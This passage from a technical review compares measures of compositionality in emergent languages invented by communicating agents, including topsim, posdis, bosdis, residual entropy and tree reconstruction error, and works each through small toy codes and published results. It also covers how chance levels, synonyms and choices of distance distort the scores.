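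Gilberti and colleagues based a measurement on this dependence. Human languages often fuse several attributes into one unit. The Spanish verb ending *-amos*, for example, expresses first person, plural and present tense. For every pair of attributes, the researchers merge the two into one, so that a change in either or both counts as a single difference, and recalculate topsim. They keep the highest result. The score rose from 0.24 to 0.41 for an artificial language with fused symbols, but fell from 0.63 to 0.39 for a regular language with separate symbols.

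They then trained agents on objects with one attribute of 42 values, comparable to verb stems, and three attributes of two values, comparable to tense or person. The average topsim was 0.086. Merging the best-fitting pair of attributes raised it to about 0.127, which closed only a small part of the gap to a fully regular language. Fusion was more common between two small attributes than between a small attribute and the large one, as in human languages.

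Attributes that the agents never mention lower the score too. Suppose a sender in the four-object world names only the color, with 0 for red and 1 for blue. Its topsim is 1 when measured against color alone, but 0.5 when measured against color and shape. F also scores 0.5 against color and shape, although it identifies every object and the color-only code does not convey shape.

### What stands for meaning when the inputs are images

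When agents see images, researchers have to supply the meanings, which is fairly easy for computer-generated scenes because the color, shape and position of each object are set in the program that draws them. Lazaridou and colleagues used such scenes in the second half of their study and compared messages with four attributes: the color of the floor and the color, shape and location of the object. Topsim was 0.13 in a game with 20 candidates and between 0.006 and 0.07 in three games with two candidates. In one of the two-candidate games, the agents used five messages that sorted the objects perfectly by color, but topsim was only 0.06 because the messages left out the other three attributes.

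These values are lower than the 0.13 to 0.26 that the same researchers found with symbolic input, but the two sets of scores measure agreement with different meanings. The symbolic-input scores compare messages with 573 properties of everyday concepts, while the image scores compare them with four attributes of simple scenes. Bailey and colleagues mistakenly describe the images as photographs of the same concepts, which would have made the two sets of scores much easier to compare.

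Ordinary photographs have no list of true attributes, so researchers can instead run each picture through an image-recognition network and use the resulting list of numbers, called an embedding, as its meaning. Bailey and colleagues report that Chaabouni and co-workers and Rita and co-workers both did this with embeddings of 2,048 entries, which the agents also received as input. Topsim then measures whether pictures with similar embeddings get similar messages, so a different network could give a different score for the same language.

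Garcia and colleagues, also described in the survey, took the meanings from the agents' own internal representations. This avoids imposing an outside description, but the representations change as the agents learn. Bouchacourt and Baroni found in 2018 that distances between agents' representations match distances between the inputs less and less as training goes on. If topsim rises during training, the messages may have become more regular, or the representations may have moved closer to the messages.

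### Which messages, which objects and which correlation

A trained sender usually assigns a probability to each symbol. To calculate topsim, a researcher can sample from these probabilities, as in training, or always take the most probable symbol (greedy selection). Lazaridou and colleagues use greedy selection, as does *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* instead uses the message the sender sent most often for each object during play.

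The choice between greedy selection and sampling can change the score of an unchanged sender. Suppose a sender follows P but has two symbols for red, 0 and 2, and picks 0 with a probability just over one half. Greedy selection always yields 0 and a topsim of 1. With sampling, the messages for the red circle and the red square begin with different symbols about half of the time. When they do, topsim is 0.71, so the average over many samples is about 0.85. Sampling therefore lowers the score for random variation that greedy selection removes, as if the variation were a lack of structure. Many training methods reward senders for staying somewhat random, so they will tend to produce lower scores under sampling even if the most probable messages are just as regular.

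Topsim also depends on the set of objects, especially if some occur more than once. Including each of the four objects twice when calculating topsim for X raises the score from −0.5 to 0.2, although the language is the same. The score rises because the four pairs of duplicates have a distance of zero in both lists. Repeats arise easily when a collection contains several pictures with the same attributes. Listing each combination of attributes once, as *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* did with its 32 objects, avoids this.

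The choice of correlation usually matters less. Spearman's correlation measures only whether larger differences in meaning go with larger differences between messages. Pearson's measures how closely the relation follows a straight line, so it also depends on the sizes of the distances. In the four-object examples the two agree, because each list contains only two different values. For the attribute code with Hamming distance between messages and Euclidean distance between objects, Spearman's correlation is 1 and Pearson's is 0.996. The gap can be wider when a few pairs are much farther apart than the rest. Vithanage and colleagues needed Pearson's correlation to train agents on topsim directly, because ranks can't be differentiated.

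Whichever of these choices is made, topsim describes only the sender's messages, so a high score is not evidence that the receiver understands them symbol by symbol.

### Compositional languages with low scores

Besides synonyms and free word order, Bailey and colleagues name homonymy and negation as features of human languages that lower topsim. Each can be tried out on the four objects:

- **Synonymy** means having several forms for one meaning. If P is changed so that the red square is 21 instead of 01, with 2 as a second symbol for red, topsim falls from 1 to 0.71. The messages for the two red objects now differ in both symbols, as if the objects had nothing in common.
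- **Homonymy** means having several meanings for one form. X can be read as such a language. Its first symbol gives the color, and its second symbol 0 means "circle" after 0 and "square" after 1. A receiver that knows this rule can decode every message, but topsim is −0.5.
- **Free word order** accounts for F's score of 0.5.
- **Negation** can turn a small change in form into a large change in meaning. Suppose the red circle is 00, the red square is 01, and a prefix n means "the opposite in both respects". The blue square is then n00 and the blue circle n01. Objects that differ in everything get messages only one symbol apart, and topsim is again −0.5.

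Synonyms had this effect in languages that agents invented. *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* prints two emergent languages for objects with eight colors and four shapes. In the first, which scored 0.97, every color had its own first symbol and every shape its own second symbol, except that the message for the yellow circle used a different symbol for "circle". In the second, which had a reported score of 0.83, the color symbols were just as regular apart from one ambiguous message, but "square" had two symbols and "star" had three. A calculation from the printed messages shows that the synonyms alone are enough to lower the score to that level.

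Synonyms leave a language compositional because, as *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) points out, each can still combine with the rest of a message. Homonyms are harder to classify. If context settles which meaning applies, the language loses no information, but the more each symbol's meaning depends on the others, the closer the language comes to a holistic one. Definitions of compositionality differ on where to draw the line, so a low score for a language that relies on context in this way may be correct under a narrow definition.

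Gilberti and colleagues provided a rough human reference point by scoring sets of Spanish and Arabic verb forms in the same way as their emergent languages, with stem, tense and person as the attributes. In the game whose attributes had 42, two and three values, most emergent languages scored below the human ones, and only one, at 0.507, reached the human range. So a topsim of about 0.5 is not a poor result for this kind of task. The comparison covers only verbs in two languages, and the human scores reflect fused endings and irregular forms as well as compositional structure.

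Researchers have responded by reporting other measures alongside topsim. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), which compares languages shaped by people and by large language models, measures synonymy, homonymy and word-order freedom separately, so readers can at least see whether a low topsim score coincides with a lot of variation. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) searched messages for recurring units that carry meaning. Most units stood for a single attribute value, which suggests some compositionality, but the size of the units' meanings showed no obvious relation to the languages' topsim. Bailey and colleagues still recommend topsim as a standard measure, but want researchers to extend it into a family of scores that tolerate synonyms and free word order.

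### High scores from collapsed languages

Topsim can also be too high. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) warn in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* that it can rise when meanings and forms both collapse, that is, when a sender comes to express fewer different things in fewer ways.

In the extreme case, a collection of messages contains only two meanings, each repeated many times and always expressed by its own message. Every pair of items then either has the same meaning and the same message or differs in both, so the correlation is 1, whatever the two messages look like. X would score 1 if its sender talked only about red circles and blue squares. If every message is the same, all message distances are zero and the correlation is undefined. Software may report this as an error or as zero, which affects any average over several runs.

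Collapse is less of a danger in the usual games, where the researcher fixes the set of objects and tests each one. It becomes a problem when the meanings come from what the agents happen to encounter, from their own representations, or from text they produce. Guo and colleagues repeatedly retrained language models on text generated by the previous generation, and compared the roles in each sentence (who gave what to whom) with its grammatical pattern. Without filtering, their version of topsim rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

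A rise in topsim like the one in the early generations could come from growing regularity or from shrinking variety. To help tell these apart, Guo and colleagues tracked the effective rank of meanings and forms, which is roughly the number of independent ways each varies. If topsim rises while both ranks fall, collapse is a likely explanation. They also calculated posdis, which is based on message positions instead of distances between pairs, and compared the observed correlation with those from 10,000 random reassignments of forms to meanings.

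## Other measures of compositionality and their tests on known languages

Topsim compares whole messages with whole objects. Most of the alternatives measure which symbol or position within a message goes with which attribute. Each suits languages built in a particular way, and the three toy languages from the previous section show the differences. P gives the color and then the shape, using the same two symbols for both. X is P with two messages swapped. F has one symbol for each value but varies the order of the symbols.

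### Posdis and bosdis

Topsim can give the same score to languages built on different principles. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced two measures that are more specific. Both use the entropy H of a symbol, which measures how unpredictable it is. The entropy is 1 bit if only two symbols occur in a position and are equally common, and 0 if the symbol never changes. The mutual information I between a symbol and an attribute is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

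Positional disentanglement (posdis) measures how far each message position carries information about one attribute only:

posdis = (1/L) × Σ_j [ I(s_j; a_1) − I(s_j; a_2) ] / H(s_j)

Here L is the message length and s_j is the symbol in position j. This symbol gives the most information about attribute a_1 and the second most about a_2. The calculation skips positions whose symbol never changes.

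- In P, the first symbol gives one bit about color and none about shape, and the second does the opposite. Both positions score 1, so posdis is 1.
- In X, the first symbol again gives the color. The second is 0 for red circles and blue squares, so on its own it reveals nothing about either attribute. Posdis is 0.5.
- In F, the first symbol is s for both squares, p for the red circle and q for the blue one. Its entropy is 1.5 bits. It always reveals the shape (1 bit) and reveals the color half of the time (0.5 bits), so the position scores (1 − 0.5)/1.5 = 1/3. The second position works out the same, and posdis is 1/3.

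Bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis) replaces positions with counts:

bosdis = (1/V) × Σ_j [ I(n_j; a_1) − I(n_j; a_2) ] / H(n_j)

where V is the vocabulary size and n_j is the number of times symbol j occurs in a message. F scores 1, because each of its symbols appears exactly when one particular value is present. P scores 0. Its messages contain two zeros for the red circle, none for the blue square and one for the other two objects, which says as much about color as about shape. X scores 1/3, because its circles get two equal symbols (00 or 11) and its squares get one of each, so the counts reveal more about shape than about color.

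Posdis therefore ranks the languages P, X, F, and bosdis ranks them F, X, P. Topsim gives a third order, P, F, X.

Chaabouni and colleagues made the same point with three hand-made languages for 16 objects. Two of them had a topsim of 0.75, but one scored 0.79 on posdis and 0.13 on bosdis, while the other scored 0.43 and 1. In the languages that their trained agents invented, the rank correlation was 0.08 between topsim and posdis, 0.38 between topsim and bosdis, and 0.31 between posdis and bosdis. They call these correlations reassuring because all three were statistically significant, but 0.08 is so weak that topsim is almost useless for predicting a language's posdis.

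The third hand-made language uses only four of the eight available symbols, which exposes an ambiguity in the formula for bosdis. Its published score of 0.42 requires dividing the sum by four, but the printed formula divides by the vocabulary size, which is eight and would give 0.21. Two programs that treat unused symbols differently can therefore give scores that differ by a factor of two for the same messages.

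Posdis and bosdis can also be high when a language leaves out an attribute. If a sender names only the color, with one symbol for red and another for blue, both measures are 1 even though no message conveys shape. Topsim for this code was 0.5. A high posdis or bosdis is hard to interpret without knowing the agents' accuracy.

Synonyms lower both scores. If a sender follows P but picks at random between two symbols for red, posdis falls from 1 to 0.83, because the first position becomes less predictable without carrying more information.

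To illustrate an intermediate score, Chaabouni and colleagues analyzed one emergent language with a posdis of 0.70. It used three-symbol messages to describe objects with two attributes, each with 100 possible values. The third symbol mostly encoded the first attribute, and the second symbol mostly encoded the second. To see what the receiver relied on, the researchers shuffled symbols between messages. The receiver got the first attribute right 89% of the time when only the third symbol stayed in place, and the second attribute right 68% of the time when only the second symbol did.

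The first symbol was nearly useless alone, but shuffling it reduced joint accuracy on the two attributes from 100% to 61%. It resolved cases that the other two symbols left ambiguous. A middling posdis score can therefore come from a mostly regular language with some ambiguity, which human languages also have.

### Four more formulas

**Context independence**, which Bogin and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures whether each attribute value has a symbol of its own:

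CI = (1/n) × Σ_c p(s_c | c) × p(c | s_c)

The sum runs over all n attribute values c, and s_c is the symbol that most strongly indicates c. The first factor is the share of messages about c that contain s_c, which synonyms lower. The second is the share of messages containing s_c that are about c, which homonyms lower. F scores 1. P scores only 0.67, because the symbol 0 occurs in both messages about red objects and in the one about the blue circle. The measure ignores position, so it treats any reuse of a symbol in a second position as ambiguity.

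**Conflict count**, from Kuciński and colleagues (2020), does take position into account. It pairs each message position with one attribute. The principal meaning m(s, j) of symbol s in position j is the value it most often accompanies there, and every message in which it accompanies a different value is a conflict:

conflicts = min over pairings of Σ_{s,j} Σ_{v ≠ m(s,j)} count(s, j, v)

where count(s, j, v) is the number of objects with value v whose message has s in position j. P has no conflicts, F has one and X has two. Synonyms cause none, since two symbols can share a principal meaning. But the measure is undefined unless messages have exactly as many symbols as objects have attributes. It is also a raw total, so two conflicts among four objects mean much more than two among a thousand.

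**Residual entropy**, which Resnick and colleagues introduced in 2020 for messages made of two symbols, lets several positions encode one attribute together. It divides the positions into groups, one for each attribute, and measures how much uncertainty about the attribute remains once its group is known:

RE = min over groupings of (1/N) × Σ_i H(A_i | m[p_i]) / H(A_i)

N is the number of attributes, A_i is the value of attribute i, and m[p_i] stands for the symbols in that attribute's group of positions. Lower scores are better, and 0 means every attribute can be read from its own group. P scores 0, F scores 0.25 and X scores 0.5.

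This measure handles two cases that others get wrong. The color-only code scores 0.5, because nothing in the message reduces uncertainty about shape. The regular code with a block of three binary symbols for each letter had a topsim of only 0.497 and has a perfect posdis but a bosdis of 0, the worst score. On this measure it scores 0, which is perfect. The measure still penalizes free word order, as F shows, and the number of groupings grows exponentially with message length. Bailey and colleagues describe a shortcut by Perkins, which assigns each position to the attribute it reveals most about.

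**Tree reconstruction error (TRE)**, from Andreas (2019), is the most general of the four. The researcher describes each object as a combination of concepts, such as ⟨red, circle⟩, and chooses a rule ∘ for combining them. A program then learns a list of numbers φ_i for every concept, so that combining these lists reproduces the real messages as closely as possible:

f̂(concept i) = φ_i

f̂(⟨x, y⟩) = f̂(x) ∘ f̂(y)

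TRE = min over φ of the average δ( f̂(d), f(d) )

Here d is the description of an object, f(d) is the sender's message, f̂(d) is the reconstruction and δ is a distance between the message and its reconstruction. An error of 0 means the chosen rule can rebuild every message from its parts.

The error depends heavily on the choice of rule. Suppose the rule is linear, so that color and shape each add their own contribution to the score of every possible symbol, and δ is the usual penalty for giving the right symbol a low probability. The error for P and F can then get arbitrarily close to 0. But X's second symbol depends on how color and shape combine, which no sum of separate contributions can reproduce. The best a linear rule can do is give the right symbol a probability of 1/2, for an error of ln 2, or 0.69. If the rule allows color and shape to interact, the error for X drops to 0 as well.

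The table shows all the scores, calculated from the formulas.

| Measure | Best value | P | X | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topsim | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Posdis | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Bosdis | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Context independence | 1 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Conflict count | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Residual entropy | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| TRE with a linear rule | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

X comes last on five of the seven measures. The measures differ mainly in how they rank P and F, which depends on whether a compositional language should rely on position or on dedicated symbols.

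### Nine constructed languages

*Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) tests seven measures on a wider range of known languages. It distinguishes trivial from non-trivial compositionality. In a trivially compositional language, the meaning of a phrase is the overlap of the meanings of its parts, so a "blue circle" is anything that is both blue and a circle. Human languages often combine meanings in more complex ways. For example, a "good cook" is someone who cooks well, who need not be a good person.

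Their objects had 25 colors and 25 shapes. One language was trivially compositional, six were non-trivially compositional, and two were not compositional. The examples below come from smaller versions they print.

| Language | How it works |
|---|---|
| Trivial | Every color and shape has its own symbol, in a fixed order: blue circle is *hi*, blue square is *hf* |
| Order-sensitive | Colors and shapes share symbols: *d* means blue in first position and square in second |
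| Negation | One shape is the negation of the other: blue box is *ax*, blue circle is *a!x* |
| Context-sensitive | The sender names only what the situation requires: *e*, *h* or *eh* for a blue circle |
| Entangled | Colors and shapes are numbered, and the two symbols stand for their difference and their sum, starting again from zero after the last symbol |
| Rotated | Also uses the difference and the sum, but without starting again |
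| Diagonal | One symbol gives the sum, and the other shows which color and shape produced it |
| Holistic | Every object gets an arbitrary message of its own |
| Random | Every symbol is drawn at random, so two objects can share a message |

Nearly all the measures gave the trivial language a high score and the holistic and random ones a low score. Korbak and colleagues found that topsim, posdis, bosdis, context independence and conflict count detected only the simplest of the non-trivial languages, such as negation and order-sensitivity. This holds only for the five measures taken together, not for each one separately. By its formula, bosdis is exactly 0 for the order-sensitive language, which works like P, because each symbol's count is equally informative about color and shape. Conflict count is undefined for the negation and context-sensitive languages, whose messages don't have one symbol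 per attribute.

The remaining measure besides TRE was the accuracy of a newly trained receiver on unseen combinations. It was low for every non-trivial language except the order-sensitive one. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the receiver may have been too limited to learn the more complicated rules. If so, the low accuracy reflects the receiver's limits as well as the properties of the languages.

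Only TRE gave high scores to all six non-trivial languages. It tests the general definition, that a message is some function of its parts, while the other measures test for one particular kind of function. But the researcher has to supply much of the answer by giving TRE a list of the concepts, the order in which they combine, and the form of the combining rule. Korbak and colleagues knew the concepts and their structure because they had built the languages, but in an emergent language these are often what the researcher wants to find out. The order matters for complex scenes, such as Bailey and colleagues' example of a red ball on a brown table, where the description has to specify which object is on the other.

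The form of the rule mattered just as much. Addition and the linear rule gave similar results. When the rule was a small neural network, the error was low even for the random and holistic languages, because the network was flexible enough to memorize arbitrary messages. Using the network also failed to identify the context-sensitive language as compositional. Korbak and colleagues point out that any language may count as compositional if nothing restricts the rule.

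The linear rule also succeeded partly because of the languages chosen. The printed example of the entangled language has ten symbols for five colors and five shapes, so the sums run only from 0 to 8 and never wrap around to zero, and a linear rule can reproduce them. With only five symbols, most of the same pattern would wrap around, and the linear rule could do no better than guessing, as with X's second symbol. A language can follow a simple rule and still score poorly on TRE if the researcher has not allowed for that kind of rule.

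The test rebuilds the sender's messages from concepts, so it measures whether a language is compositional for the sender producing it. Bailey and colleagues ask whether the same languages would pass a test that goes from messages to meanings, as a receiver does, but nobody knows the answer.

A newer proposal relies on compression instead of a rule that the researcher picks. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) defines the score of a language as

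C = K(Z) / K(Z | W)

where K(Z) is the length of the shortest description of the meanings and K(Z | W) is the length of the shortest description for someone who already has the sentences. If the sentences follow simple rules, they make the meanings much easier to describe, and C is high. If the link between the two is arbitrary, C is 1. One language that agents developed through ordinary training scored 1, the lowest possible value. Topsim has no such fixed point, and the paper argues that it can at best rank languages against each other. But shortest descriptions can't be calculated exactly, so C depends on a learned model's estimate of them.

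### How much synonyms and paraphrases cost

The nine languages show whether a measure detects a type of structure, but not how far its score drops when a language has slightly less of it. *What Meaning-Form Correlation Has to Compose With* (Mickus, Bernard and Paperno, 2020) varies the amount of structure in small steps. It measures meaning-form correlation, the general method behind topsim, with Pearson's correlation and a test against random reassignments of messages to meanings.

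Each meaning consisted of five yes-or-no concepts. In the fully compositional languages, every concept had its own symbols. The researchers varied how many concepts shared a single unanalyzable symbol, how many synonyms each value had, how many meaningless symbols every message contained, and how many messages they generated for each meaning. They made 50 languages for each combination of these settings and estimated the average effect of each change, starting from a fitted score of 0.40.

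| Change to the language | Estimated effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Two of the five concepts share a symbol | −0.02 |
| Three share a symbol | −0.06 |
| Four share a symbol | −0.11 |
| All five share a symbol (holistic) | −0.20 |
| Two synonyms for each value | −0.10 |
| Three synonyms for each value | −0.14 |
| One meaningless symbol in each message | −0.10 |
| Three meaningless symbols in each message | −0.15 |
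| Up to two messages for each meaning | +0.03 |
| Up to three messages for each meaning | +0.04 |

Giving every value a second form lowered the score almost six times as much as fusing two concepts, although only the fusion makes the language less compositional. Three synonyms lowered it more than fusing four of the five concepts. If one emergent language scores 0.1 below another, the reason may be a large loss of structure or just a few extra synonyms.

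These estimates are averages over all combinations and are only approximate. The fitted model gives a score of about 0.2 for a holistic language with no synonyms or meaningless symbols, when the score should be about 0. The problem is still serious, because the correlation was not statistically significant in 15% of the combinations in which some compositional structure remained.

Paraphrases had the opposite effect and raised topsim. Messages with the same meaning tend to share some symbols, so paraphrases add pairs with no distance in meaning and little distance in form. Listing every object twice similarly raised X's topsim from −0.5 to 0.2. Sampling three messages per object will therefore tend to give a higher score than sampling one, even from the same sender.

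Mickus and colleagues also tried the method on English, using 4,123 dictionary definitions. They treated each definition as having the meaning of the word it defines, and measured distances between meanings with word embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together for words with similar uses. The scores were low and depended heavily on the choice of distance. With Euclidean distance they often reached 0.1 or more, over twice the values for cosine distance, even though cosine distance agreed better with people's judgments of similarity. In one case, dividing the distance between definitions by their length made the highest correlation insignificant. Removing common function words raised the score in most set-ups. Replacing synonyms with a single standard word had no consistent effect, though the replacement method was crude.

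English definitions are compositional, so a correlation near 0.1 does not prove that a language lacks compositionality. For texts like these, the choice of distance measure can affect the correlation more than their structure does.

### Graded grammars and expected ranges

A more systematic test would apply all measures to the same games and the same graded series of languages. *Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, a 2024 conference abstract by Jakubauskaitė, Alhama and Le, describes such a project. The researchers are pairing a set of referential games with grammars that range from barely to highly compositional, and applying topsim, posdis and bosdis to the messages these grammars generate. Some of the grammars include case marking (endings that show a word's role in the sentence) and polysemy (one form with several meanings). The results could show whether a measure rises steadily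 with compositionality or only separates the extremes, but apparently none have been published yet.

Gilberti and colleagues have provided reference values for the case where agents have too few characters to use a separate one for every attribute value. They calculated bosdis as well as topsim for their artificial languages, and counted how many passes through the training data a new receiver needed to exceed 99% accuracy.

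| Artificial language | Topsim | Bosdis | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters of different attributes interleaved | 0.62 | 0.08 | 5 |
| Units of varying length | 0.45 | 0.09 | 10 |
| Fused attributes | 0.24 | 0.13 | 29 |
| Random | 0 | 0.001 | over 100 |

Bosdis stays close to 0.1 even for regular languages, because each character has to appear in many different units. In a game with a large vocabulary, a bosdis of 0.1 would be a sign of a highly irregular language. Here the fused language has the highest bosdis of the four, although its topsim is lower than that of the two regular languages and a new receiver takes much longer to learn it.

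One remedy is to find the multi-character units first, then calculate bosdis for those. Gilberti and colleagues did this with two segmentation methods. One, byte-pair encoding, repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring characters into a new unit. They then divided the bosdis of the units by that of the single characters. A ratio above 1 is supposed to show that the units are meaningful. The ratio was 5.1 for the language with units of varying length, but 8.3 for the random language, and as high as 19.5 when the merging continued as far as possible. The random language's single-character bosdis is so close to zero that any accidental regularity in the units makes the ratio large. Reporting both scores along with the ratio would reveal such cases.

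The ratio can also miss real structure. Up to 76% of the sets of Spanish verb forms passed this test with one of the two methods, compared with at most 8% of the Arabic sets. Arabic often splits its meaningful units by placing vowels between the consonants of a root, and both methods look only for unbroken strings of characters.

The human data also complicate the finding on fusion, because the pattern in most of the emergent languages is closer to Arabic than to Spanish. In six of eight emergent languages, the two most closely fused attributes were the small ones, comparable to tense and person. Tense and person were also the most closely fused pair in 78% of the Arabic sets, but in only 30% of the Spanish sets. In Spanish, the verb stem fused most often with tense (48%), possibly because different classes of verbs take different endings.

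### Finding the units of meaning

Posdis, bosdis and context independence treat the single symbol as the unit of meaning. Boldt and Mortensen tested whether that is justified in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*. A morpheme is the smallest piece of a language that carries meaning, such as "play" and "-ed" in "played". Their algorithm, CSAR, takes a list of messages with their meanings and extracts morphemes in four steps:

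1. Count how often every string of neighboring symbols occurs together with every set of attribute values.
2. Select the pair with the highest mutual information, that is, the pair where the presence of one best predicts the presence of the other.
3. Remove that pair from all the messages and meanings in which both parts occur.
4. Repeat with whatever is left.

In F, the symbol p occurs in both messages about red objects and in no others, so p and "red" share 1 bit. The whole message pr and the meaning "red circle" also always occur together, but they are rarer, so they share only 0.81 bits. The algorithm therefore picks out the single symbols and finds all four morphemes.

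The algorithm handles P badly because it ignores a symbol's position in the message. The symbol 0 occurs in three of the four messages and shares only 0.31 bits with "red", so the algorithm picks whole messages instead. It would describe P, a perfectly regular code, as four unrelated names, partly because the world is so small. With five colors and five shapes, a single symbol would share 0.37 bits with its meaning, and a whole message only 0.24.

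Nobody knows the true morphemes of an emergent language, so Boldt and Mortensen first tested CSAR on generated languages, whose morphemes were known. It recovered them much better than standard methods for aligning words in translations. Most of its incorrect morphemes had just one symbol or attribute value too many or too few. It did worst on small collections of messages, morphemes that shared symbols, and non-compositional languages. It also found sensible units in human language, including the English past-tense ending and the synonyms "bike" and "bicycle" in image captions.

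They then applied it to five emergent languages. In the table, synonymy is the entropy of the forms for a given meaning, so 1 bit corresponds to two equally common forms.

| Game | Symbols per morpheme | Attribute values per morpheme | Synonymy (bits) | Topsim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic input, four attributes with four values | 3.07 | 1.37 | 1.52 | 0.35 |
| Symbolic input, eight yes-or-no attributes | 2.08 | 1.55 | 1.91 | 0.39 |
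| Images, one target | 1.76 | 1.01 | 2.99 | 0.04 |
| Images, several targets with something in common | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.43 | 0.15 |
| Same, but the receiver sees different examples | 1.89 | 1.43 | 1.04 | 0.17 |

The average morpheme had between 1.5 and 3 symbols, so a measure that scores one symbol at a time will often score fragments of words. This was a problem for posdis, bosdis and context independence even in games where the vocabulary was not deliberately kept small.

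As noted earlier, topsim and morphemes showed no obvious correlation. If they measured the same property, languages whose morphemes stand for a single value should have a high topsim, but the five languages lean the other way. The language with the simplest meanings, at 1.01 values per morpheme, has by far the lowest topsim. Synonyms may explain this, since the language has 2.99 bits of synonymy, equivalent to about eight equally common forms for each meaning, and experiments by Mickus and colleagues show that synonyms strongly lower this kind of score. But five languages from different games are too few to settle the matter, as Boldt and Mortensen acknowledge.

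Matching an emergent language's words with human concepts also makes a score easier to interpret. *Concept-Best-Matching* (2024) searches for the best overall pairing between the two and derives a score from it. Researchers can inspect the pairing to see which concepts have a clear word. By this measure, the leading training methods of the time did not produce satisfactory languages.

Recent studies tend to report several measures together. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) used five in *CTD*, including posdis, bosdis, context independence and concept matching, and reported perfect compositionality on several datasets. They set the message length equal to the number of concepts the sender had to express, which makes a code with one symbol per concept possible. Most of these measures give high scores to such a code. Agents that must choose their own message length could develop an equally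 regular language with longer words and score lower on the same measures.

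## Effects of the game, the inputs and the channel

Each combination of message length, number of objects and alphabet size has its own chance level and its own maximum score.

### What luck can produce

In the four-object world, 8 of the 24 one-to-one codes have a topsim of 1 and the other 16 have −0.5, so the average is 0. Because a third of the codes get a perfect score, such a score is weak evidence that the agents had any reason to develop a regular language.

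Chance affects topsim much less when there are more objects. With n objects, the standard deviation of topsim over all one-to-one codes is √(2/(n(n − 3))) if the objects include every combination of attribute values, the messages include every combination of symbols, and both distances are Hamming distances.

| World | Objects | Standard deviation | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attributes, two values | 4 | 0.71 | 1 in 3 |
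| Three attributes, two values | 8 | 0.22 | 1 in 840 |
| Two attributes, three values | 9 | 0.19 | 1 in 5,040 |
| Two attributes, four values | 16 | 0.10 | 1 in 18 billion |

A topsim of 0.2 is less than one standard deviation above the average with eight objects, about two above it with 16, and more than three above it with 25.

With spare messages, a language is also less likely to score well by chance. Suppose each of the four objects gets a different message, drawn at random from those the channel allows. When messages are two symbols long, the chance of a perfect score is 1 in 3 with an alphabet of two, 1 in 42 with an alphabet of three, and about 1 in 380 with an alphabet of five. With an alphabet of two and messages three symbols long, it is 1 in 35.

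### Pairing an object with itself

Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021), in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, calculated the expected topsim of a random one-to-one code with two-symbol messages. They found that it is above zero and, for an alphabet of five symbols, at most 0.2. They use this value as a reference point for their results.

The two averages differ because Kuciński and colleagues draw the two objects in a pair independently, so some pairs contain the same object twice. These self-pairs raise topsim just as duplicate objects do. In the four-object world, a quarter of the draws are self-pairs. P still scores 1, but X's score rises from −0.5 to 0.5, as do the scores of the other imperfect codes. The average becomes (8 × 1 + 16 × 0.5)/24, or 2/3. With five symbols and 25 objects, one draw in 25 is a self-pair, and the average is about 0.16. Without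 self-pairs, the average is exactly 0 in both worlds.

One of their own results suggests that the published scores include pairs with identical attributes. The agents described images of objects with four shapes and four colors. In one condition, the researchers cut the images into small tiles, shuffled the tiles and added noise to the channel. At moderate noise levels, accuracy was 25% and the conflict count was about 12. Both values match a code for 16 objects that conveys only one attribute, so that the receiver has to guess the other. The topsim of such a code is 0.61 without pairs that have identical attributes and 0.69 with them. The published value is 0.68. The chance level in these experiments is therefore probably about 0.23, not zero.

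### Ceilings and a common scale

The best possible score also varies, so *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* reports topsim as a fraction of the perfect code's score. Posdis has the same problem, because the perfect code scored 1 in the study's first game but only 0.329 in its second.

A more general correction also subtracts the chance level:

rescaled score = (score − chance)/(ceiling − chance)

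A value of 0 means the language matches the average for an arbitrary code, and 1 means it matches the perfect code. If chance is zero, the formula simply divides the score by the ceiling. Rescaling can also remove the effect of self-pairs. For example, with self-pairs included, X scores 0.5, chance is 2/3 and the ceiling is 1, so the rescaled score is −0.5, the same as X's ordinary topsim.

The chance level for accuracy may be higher than uniform guessing among the candidates would suggest. In the first game with frozen language models, the receiver chose among eight candidates, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. But an object with a repeated letter produces a message with a repeated block, so a receiver that knows nothing else about the code can discard every candidate with a different pattern of repetition and reach 58.9% accuracy. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect accuracy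 is 1, the best accuracy, 90.6%, becomes 0.89 with the lower baseline and 0.77 with the higher one.

The correction can produce a rescaled score above 1, because the ceiling is only the score of a reference code that the researcher chose, and another code may score higher. A low ceiling also magnifies small differences. In the second game, where the ceiling for topsim is 0.183, a difference of 0.02 becomes 0.11 after rescaling. The formula also uses only the average score of the arbitrary codes, so it can't show how often chance alone would produce a given score. In the four-object world, a third of the arbitrary codes still get a rescaled score of 1. Comparing the language with many random reassignments of its own messages would show how often chance produces a score like its own.

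Rescaling also doesn't make the values between 0 and 1 comparable. Swapping the messages of two objects that differ in one attribute lowers the topsim of a perfect code from 1 to −0.5 in the four-object world, but only to 0.79 in a world with two attributes of four values each. Both resulting languages contain the same single irregularity, but rescaling changes neither score because chance is already 0 and the ceiling is already 1 in both worlds.

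### Noise that favors separate symbols

Some changes to the channel alter the language. Kuciński and colleagues tested whether noise makes languages more compositional. The sender saw an image and wrote two symbols, and the receiver had to name the object's shape and color. During training, the channel had a fixed probability of replacing each symbol with a different one.

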